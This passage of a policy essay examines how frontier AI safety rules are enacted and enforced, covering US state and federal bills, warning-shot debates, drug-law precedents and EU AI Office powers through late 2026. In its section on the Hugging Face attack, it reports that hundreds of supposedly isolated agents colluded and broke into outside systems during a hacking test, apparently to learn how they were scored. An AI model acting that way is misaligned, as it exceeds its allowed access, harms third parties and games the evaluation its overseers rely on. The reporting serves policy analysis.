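# Relying on institutions to carry out AI safety policy, and what that means for strategy

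## From a safety policy to a change in practice

AI safety policy consists of the laws, technical standards, official guidance and international agreements that governments use to try to limit the harm advanced AI systems could do. One example is a rule that developers must have outsiders test their models before release. For that rule to make anyone safer, a legislature has to adopt it, and someone has to work out the technical details. A regulator then needs staff and access to the models. Someone has to detect breaches, and a penalty or an order has to follow. Finally, developers have to change their conduct in a way that lowers the risk. Implementation is everything between the adoption of a policy and a change in what developers do.

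Most of this work falls to institutions, which are lasting bodies with a recognised role in making or applying rules. They include legislatures, treaty organisations, regulators and standards bodies. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information from the firms in some field, inspect them and punish them. In a standards body, experts, many of them from industry, agree on technical specifications. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that has written a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

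### Who the rules are for, and what they guard against

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers need a criterion that a court can apply, and many have chosen the amount of computation used in training. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill that became law in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

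The harms fall roughly under misuse, loss of control and accidents at scale. In misuse, a person uses a model to cause harm, for instance by getting expert help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Accidents at scale are unintended failures that become large because many people and systems depend on the same model. Legal texts classify the harms differently. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. The Illinois text covers a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do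 more than $1 billion of damage, so it doesn't cover smaller harms that add up slowly.

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. They have the training data, internal test results, versions without safeguards and the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). They can also use a model inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often do little more than put questions to a model and read the answers. The technical information they receive is limited and often impossible to verify. If they can test only the public version, its safeguards may hide what the model can do. This gap in knowledge is the main reason for wanting outside tests, but it also makes them hard to do well,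 because the tester depends on the company under test for nearly everything. Charnock and colleagues also argue that outside reviewers can expose blind spots in a company's internal evaluations.

### Following the rule through six steps

Many bills fail at adoption. California's legislature passed strict duties for large developers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*, he objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and wrote that small models could be equally or more dangerous. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill very close to the example rule. It would require developers to submit any model above 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, with daily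 fines for violators, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that submission to federal testers was still voluntary in August 2026.

Legislatures often pass a weaker version of the rule. The National Law Review explains that in California, developers must publish a report at or before each release, and large developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside evaluators. Illinois went further and became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's planning and disclosure requirements, and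 nobody has to test each model before it ships.

The European Code comes closest. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes an early draft that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". In the final text, signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exemptions. The first covers a model at least as safe as one already assessed or on the market. The second applies when the company has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

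Suppose, though, that a legislature passes the rule in its plain form. Someone must still settle what counts as a test, who counts as an outsider and how much of the model the outsider may see. Charnock and colleagues point out that the European Code asks for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and they propose three levels to fill the gap:

- At the lowest level, evaluators query the model and receive minimal information about it.
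- The middle level adds substantial information and a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words.
- At the highest level they get comprehensive information and full access, including the ability to train the model further and see what emerges.

A developer could satisfy a bare duty of outside testing at the lowest level, in an afternoon.

New York City has faced a similar problem with automated hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use them to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The city's rules specified what auditors should report and which data they should use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) shows that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Whoever makes such decisions has real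 influence over the outcome, which is one opening for regulatory capture, the steering of rules towards the interests of the industry they govern.

A regulator also needs people who can tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one. In a statement published with the Code's safety chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting called for more staff at the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They warned that ordinary civil-service recruitment would lose the best candidates to bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays more, hires faster and has drawn experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body. Sexton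 considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and asks for at least $100 million a year.

Good staff can do little without access to a company's information. Under the Illinois text, the auditor, a private firm that the developer hires and pays, may see all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The state agency and the attorney general receive the auditor's report with redactions, so they would see less than the auditor does.

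A company would struggle to hide that it had released a major model with no outside test. But a test that was too short, or that used the wrong version of the model, leaves few public traces unless the company or the evaluator discloses the problem. Charnock and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own documentation, that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Because that figure is only an example, a shorter test is not in itself a breach, which makes inadequate testing even harder for a regulator to police.

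The hiring law shows how poorly detection can work. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted the required notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Neither count proves widespread lawbreaking, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and an outsider cannot tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law. The agency in charge did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the agency's enforcement was "ineffective" and faulted its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Frontier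 AI should be easier to monitor in one respect, since a regulator would have to watch a handful of companies rather than thousands of employers, but it would have to check for considerably more technical violations.

Once a breach is known, there has to be a consequence. CeSIA puts the AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a fine for skipping the test is not an order to hold back a model that did badly on it, and the example rule requires only testing. Sexton complains that neither of the main federal proposals of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the draft it grew out of, requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce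 may then suspend or restrict the model. Anthropic's own draft bill also sets a high threshold. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it, only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, only by asking a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Under either bill, a developer could lawfully release a model even after a test found an alarming risk, if that risk was less than imminent.

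The last step is a change in conduct, but a company can comply fully without becoming any safer. It can commission the test, publish the report and release the model it was going to release anyway. Auditing paperwork encourages this, because a company can write itself a plan that is easy to follow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, tries to avoid this problem for the very largest developers by having verifiers judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, weighing the model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks. Adequacy is a better thing to check than paperwork, but it is much harder to judge. Tests can also miss a dangerous capability, in which case the rule reassures people without making them safer. And a rule about release does not address a model that escapes its developer's control while still in internal use.

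A failure at any one of the six steps can therefore leave a law in place without reducing the risk, and all six are less likely to go well than any one of them alone. However, not every step is always necessary, because the risk can also fall without enforcement. A worrying result may persuade a company to delay a release even if no regulator could have forced it to, and developers already submit to outside assessments that no law requires.

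### Acting, acting in time and acting well

Arguments about relying on institutions often conflate whether an institution will act, whether it will act in time, and whether its action will be any good. Evidence on one of these questions does little to settle the others.

It can take a long time to learn whether Congress will act at all. Eleven bills containing most of a bipartisan AI package cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, had gone to a different committee. By 1 December, one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

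Illinois did act, but its law may work too slowly. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty begins only in January 2028. The audit duty therefore starts about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. New frontier models come out months apart, so several generations could be released before the first audit. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would also involve a delay, since it gives officials 180 days after enactment to write the detailed requirements and large developers a year before their first compliance audit.

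Even when an institution acts, it may not act well. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Sexton objects that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he regards as similar in capability, was treated very differently, and the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton chose this example to support his case for a mandatory vetting system, but it does show an institution acting forcefully on weak grounds.

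A good rule can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The people who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter wrote it assuming this threshold would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years, which would spread the regulator's attention over many systems far from the frontier. They asked for a review about every two years. Newsom's veto rested on a related concern that a law based on model size would burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones.

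Someone who doubts that existing institutions will act well and in time can work on alternatives. New institutions, such as government safety institutes that test models and independent auditors that check developers' claims, could supply expertise that existing regulators lack. Pressure from campaigners, employees and voters could make companies and legislatures act sooner. Technical safety work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems safer or their risks measurable, could reduce the danger whether or not any law passes.

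## How legislatures turn warnings into law

Legislatures face far more problems than they can take up. Political scientists who study why they pick some and ignore others often start from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts, officials and lobbyists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, party strength, interest-group campaigns and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe Kingdon's "policy window" as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three. Attention soon moves elsewhere, so a workable proposal usually has to exist before the window opens.

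A crisis sometimes creates an opportunity for policy change. According to research by Thomas Birkland, summarised in Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the effect of such "focusing events" depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to mobilise. Because an issue can reach the agenda without becoming law, later scholars distinguish an agenda window, which produces a proposal or a political commitment, from a decision window, in which veto powers and party numbers determine whether it passes.

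DeLeo and his co-authors acknowledge a weakness in the framework, which is that researchers use its terms inconsistently. It is also much easier to explain afterwards that a window was open than to predict one. Still, the framework gives some idea of what to look for when people say that a frightening AI incident will finally make governments act.

### The dispute over warning shots

In *Elites and AI* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected opinions on whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine". His own answer was "probably not". He considered the hopeful argument that visible signs of danger would come first and that elites would respond to them, as they did to the risk from asteroids. But he thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that there was more than a one in ten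 chance that no visible signs would come, and that the measures elites took would probably be insufficient. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He expected developers to meet each hard problem of control after slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, which would give them practice and a commercial reason to solve it. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected a last-minute scramble that would probably come too late.

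Nate Soares, of the same institute, thought the COVID-19 pandemic had since tested the hopeful view. A "warning shot" is a smaller disaster or near miss that alerts people to a larger danger. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalls advising people in early 2021 to use the pandemic as a practice run by getting governments to restrict gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. It should have been an easy case. The pandemic had killed millions, much of the research was publicly funded, and hardly anyone stood to profit from it, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by Soares's account, the campaign for sane policy on biological risk had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that anyone who expects a warning shot to help with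 AI has to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective next time.

Readers who replied to Soares offered many counterexamples. Governments reacted strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they dealt with the Y2K computer bug and began tracking asteroids without waiting for a disaster. One reply proposed that the outcome depends on factors such as how suddenly the harm arrives, whether it could affect the decision-makers personally and whether a response is ready to use. Another pointed out that campaigners outside the AI field expect major legislation to take six to ten years, so two years of failure prove little. A defender of Soares answered that he never claimed governments do nothing right, only that AI is harder than anything they have managed before, so a plan that relies on them needs them to do better than they ever have.

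That defence is harder to refute than the original example, which later events have weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a suspension of other federally funded work of that kind until officials had written a new policy. The order fell well short of a global ban and came more than five years after the pandemic began. The COVID-19 case now looks more like evidence that governments act late than that they never act, although with a fast-moving technology, acting late may be no better than not acting.

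Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, raises a different objection, that people may not recognise a warning shot when they see one. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients in many hospitals. The first reports blame a power cut or faulty software. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has lost interest. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already have a picture of the danger, quickly recognise that the event confirms it, and know what to do next. One commenter pointed out that political scientists already study such events as "focusing events", and recommended Birkland's paper on them. If Elmore is right, whether a disaster works as a warning depends on work done beforehand, which campaigners can influence, as well as on how bad the disaster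 is.

### Two drug disasters that did produce law

American drug regulation has one of the best-known examples of a disaster leading to law. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports of deaths. The act required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

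Eight months is fast, but supporters had introduced the first version of the bill in 1933, and it had been stuck in Congress for most of the time since. The deaths gave them the votes to pass it, and they could add the requirement for safety evidence to a proposal they had spent years writing and defending.

Thalidomide led to a law even faster. Doctors in dozens of countries had given the drug to pregnant women for nausea, and thousands of children were born with severely malformed limbs. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. The *Washington Post* told her story on 15 July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver–Harris amendments on 10 October, less than three months later. Here too, Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry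 since December 1959, mainly about high prices.

The amendments show that a disaster doesn't decide what the law will contain. Their best-known provision requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide's problem was safety, and the 1938 law had already let Kelsey keep it off the market. Other provisions fitted the case better, such as stricter rules for drug trials, since the manufacturer had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors. The drug-price measures Kefauver cared about most did not survive.

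These cases show that a warning can lead to good law in under a year, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because people remember them because they worked. They also had advantages that AI lacks. The victims were identifiable, and the link from product to injury was simple enough for a newspaper headline. Congress could also give the new duties to an agency that had regulated medicines for decades, whereas no American agency has a comparable record with frontier AI.

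### What happened to AI bills before the summer of 2026

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, was the first major American attempt to place binding safety duties on frontier developers. It would have required them to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut down their models, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy researcher Leicht (2024) argues that the political opportunity ChatGPT created was too small for what campaigners attempted. He says they sought rules for systems that did not yet exist, so the costs would come at once and the benefits later. Their failure, he argues, left them facing an organised opposition that would know its lines of attack next time. He thinks the effort would have been better spent on building up government safety institutes,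 though he accepts that his case weakens if the risks arrive suddenly.

Events over the next two years only partly supported him. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law whose requirements, mostly for disclosure, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois also passed laws on frontier AI. Opponents had not prevented new laws, but the ones that passed required less than SB 1047 would have. By then, much of the fight had moved to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

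The industry wanted a single national standard. In 2025 its allies in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws by implication. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none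 of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes them all, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

Pressure from Washington may still have had an effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it but then died in the Senate. The defeat evidently did not turn Republican voters against the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who went on to unseat a sitting state senator in the party's primary with 69.5% of the vote.

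Colorado had gone further than Utah and passed a law. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, not frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits can't fully explain the change, because Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original and legislators had already postponed it once, as the EU has done with some of its own deadlines. Colorado's original duties never came into force, so after two years the legislation had not yet changed any company's legal obligations.

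New York's RAISE Act was weakened at a different stage, after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the provision that could have stopped a release, brought the text close to California's, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. New York's experience suggests that counting enacted laws is a poor measure of progress.

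### The Hugging Face attack and what followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

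Before the July attack, a discussion titled *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* included one answer that described a model caught subverting security measures in a way that only made sense if it was misaligned and trying to escape. The attack came close to that, but the agents appear to have been seeking information about their test rather than trying to escape. By Elmore's criteria, the attack did well on recognition, since OpenAI had identified the culprit within about a week. It did worse on making clear what to do next, because almost every group had its own answer. It also killed nobody, so there were no victims comparable to the children who died in 1937.

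By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), though some were meant to help the industry grow. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Other proposals would make companies liable for hacking by their agents or require them to keep a working "kill switch" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on 29 September, but it is voluntary. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could make it into a final law. The attack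 seems to have helped keep AI on the agenda, but it had not produced a decision.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was the proposal closest to ready. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, three days after OpenAI's discovery. They had released a 269-page draft containing many of the same ideas on 4 June, so the bill was largely written before the attack, as the reformers' bills had been before the drug disasters of 1937 and 1962. Preemption held the bill up. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group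 Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this turned a floor for state law into a ceiling. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to oppose it.

The version introduced in July was narrower. Its Section 9(b) would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state frontier laws. States could still protect minors and regulate those who use AI. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into "floor" preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of the month that the full text was still unpublished. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting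 and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, argues for a national rule on grounds of cost. By his association's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, and he warns that conflicting requirements fall hardest on small businesses. His concern is reasonable for AI law in general but has little to do with the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Fiefia replies that AI changes too quickly for states to be barred from acting. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in Washington on 1 December, and a barred state could not respond to a danger nobody foresaw.

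The floor is better for safety in theory, but it may make the bill harder to pass. Preemption was the main thing the industry and many Republicans stood to gain from a federal law. If California, New York and Illinois can keep stricter rules, companies have to follow federal rules on top of the state ones, so they have less reason to support the bill. A floor will also lead to arguments over which laws count as more protective. A state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does but impose smaller fines, and a court would have to decide whether the state law survives.

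| Incident or proposal | Date | First binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide deaths | Autumn 1937 | June 1938 |
| US press reports on thalidomide | July 1962 | October 1962 |
| Colorado AI Act | Signed May 2024 | Original duties never took effect |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | None; duties under SB 53 began in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | Registration from November 2026; Act in effect January 2027 |
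| Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | No new federal duty on developers by 4 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Not enacted by 4 December 2026 |

It is too soon to say that the July attack has failed as a warning, because even if Congress moved as quickly as it did after the sulfanilamide deaths, a law would not arrive until around the end of March 2027. Nobody on the December panel expected that. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Fiefia was not confident Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect a signed bill by then, and Schruers expected some progress but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Both sides of the preemption debate had doubts, since Schruers wants a single national standard and Fiefia and Butler want to protect strong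 state laws.

### What divided government means for 2027

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, while Trump remains president. Democrats can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and pass bills in the House without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so they would have to win over four Republicans there. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" and has resisted anything that might slow the industry down. If he vetoed a federal safety bill in 2027, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes.

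One way to get the president's signature is to build on what he has already asked for. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. But the framework focuses on children, electricity prices, copyright and censorship, and a law built around those issues might do little about loss of control. Democrats also haven't agreed on whether to set up a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one in the House to protect their own jurisdictions.

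Congress may not stay deadlocked on AI. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, and a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety started in November with more than two dozen members. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and states were passing laws.

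Congress may also act sooner on a related subject. In late October the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive had close ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Members already had several bills to restrict exports of advanced chips, and they began trying to attach them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December the leaders of both parties in the House had voiced support. Kingdon's three streams had come together within about a month, but the measure would restrict who may buy chips and would not require any American developer to make its models safer.

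The states may well be quicker to pass rules on developers. Starting in January, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and fully control six more state governments than before, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. Unless Congress preempts state laws, the strictest duties on American developers will probably continue to come from the states, where companies can challenge them in court and governors can still negotiate to weaken them before they take effect.

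## How regulators inspect and enforce

Once a law is in force, someone has to find out whether companies obey it and act when they don't. To do this, a regulator needs the legal power to demand information and punish a refusal, access to what it is checking, staff who can understand what they see, independence from the companies, and politicians who will support it when a large company fights back. These needs are connected. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel argues that regulators short of people and money come to rely on the firms they oversee for information and sometimes for staff, which makes them less independent as well as less competent.

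The European Commission's AI Office is the most useful case to study because it has had strong powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and has begun to use those powers. The developers' duties had already applied for a year, but until that date the office could only ask companies to cooperate. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act FAQ*.

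### From a question to a fine

The office will usually begin by asking questions. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

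If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself. According to *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, the office can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel is made up of 60 independent experts who advise the office.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission may demand for such a test. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the testers do. Few outside evaluators have ever had access like this. Independent experts may carry out the work, but the Commission must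 take into account any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it shrinks a pool of qualified people that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, already considers small.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can then ask a company to take steps to comply with the Act, or to add safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases. Christoph warns that if these early dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

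In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. On paper, this lets the Commission block a release, a power that the main American proposals either lack or reserve for imminent disasters. Because the power requires an apparent breach, a company that followed every rule but still built a dangerous model would fall under the usual, slower procedure.

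Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written answer. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the documents in the file under strict confidentiality terms. Fines for providers of general-purpose models are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The 7% figure that often appears in news reports applies instead to the Act's prohibited practices, which include systems that manipulate people or unfairly score them.

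The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that the whole sequence could take years. The Digital Services Act's main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament in January 2025 that enforcement had to be timely but also produce "decisions that stand in court" (Euronews, 2025). Careful preparation makes sense for a case about a platform's design, which changes slowly. Frontier models are replaced much faster, so the powers to demand access to a model and restrict it probably matter more for safety than the fine.

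### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia within a month of getting its powers, according to MLex. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had revealed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Mondaq gives 29 August as the date the AI Office sent the requests, while Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, and the 29th was a Saturday, an unusual day to send formal letters. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the AI Act that Virkkunen published that weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*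 (2026).

More importantly, the companies had to answer, even though Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. Mondaq explains that the office can send "simple" requests that a company may ignore, but only about certain AI systems, meaning the finished products built on models. Article 91 governs requests to model providers, and under its fifth paragraph the provider "shall supply the information requested". Virkkunen had also told Parliament in June that such requests would become mandatory in August.

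Sources also disagree about the maximum fine for not complying with a regulator's request. Christoph, writing in May, put it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Mondaq attributes those figures to Article 99, which covers AI systems, and says a model provider that ignores a request can be fined up to the full 3% or €15 million under Article 101.

Mondaq also divides the letters into two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. If that is right, most of the companies in the headline figure were asked about copyright and transparency, and far fewer had to explain how they keep their models under control. The Commission did not publish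 a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean a company has done anything wrong, though it can lead to a formal investigation.

### How many people do the work

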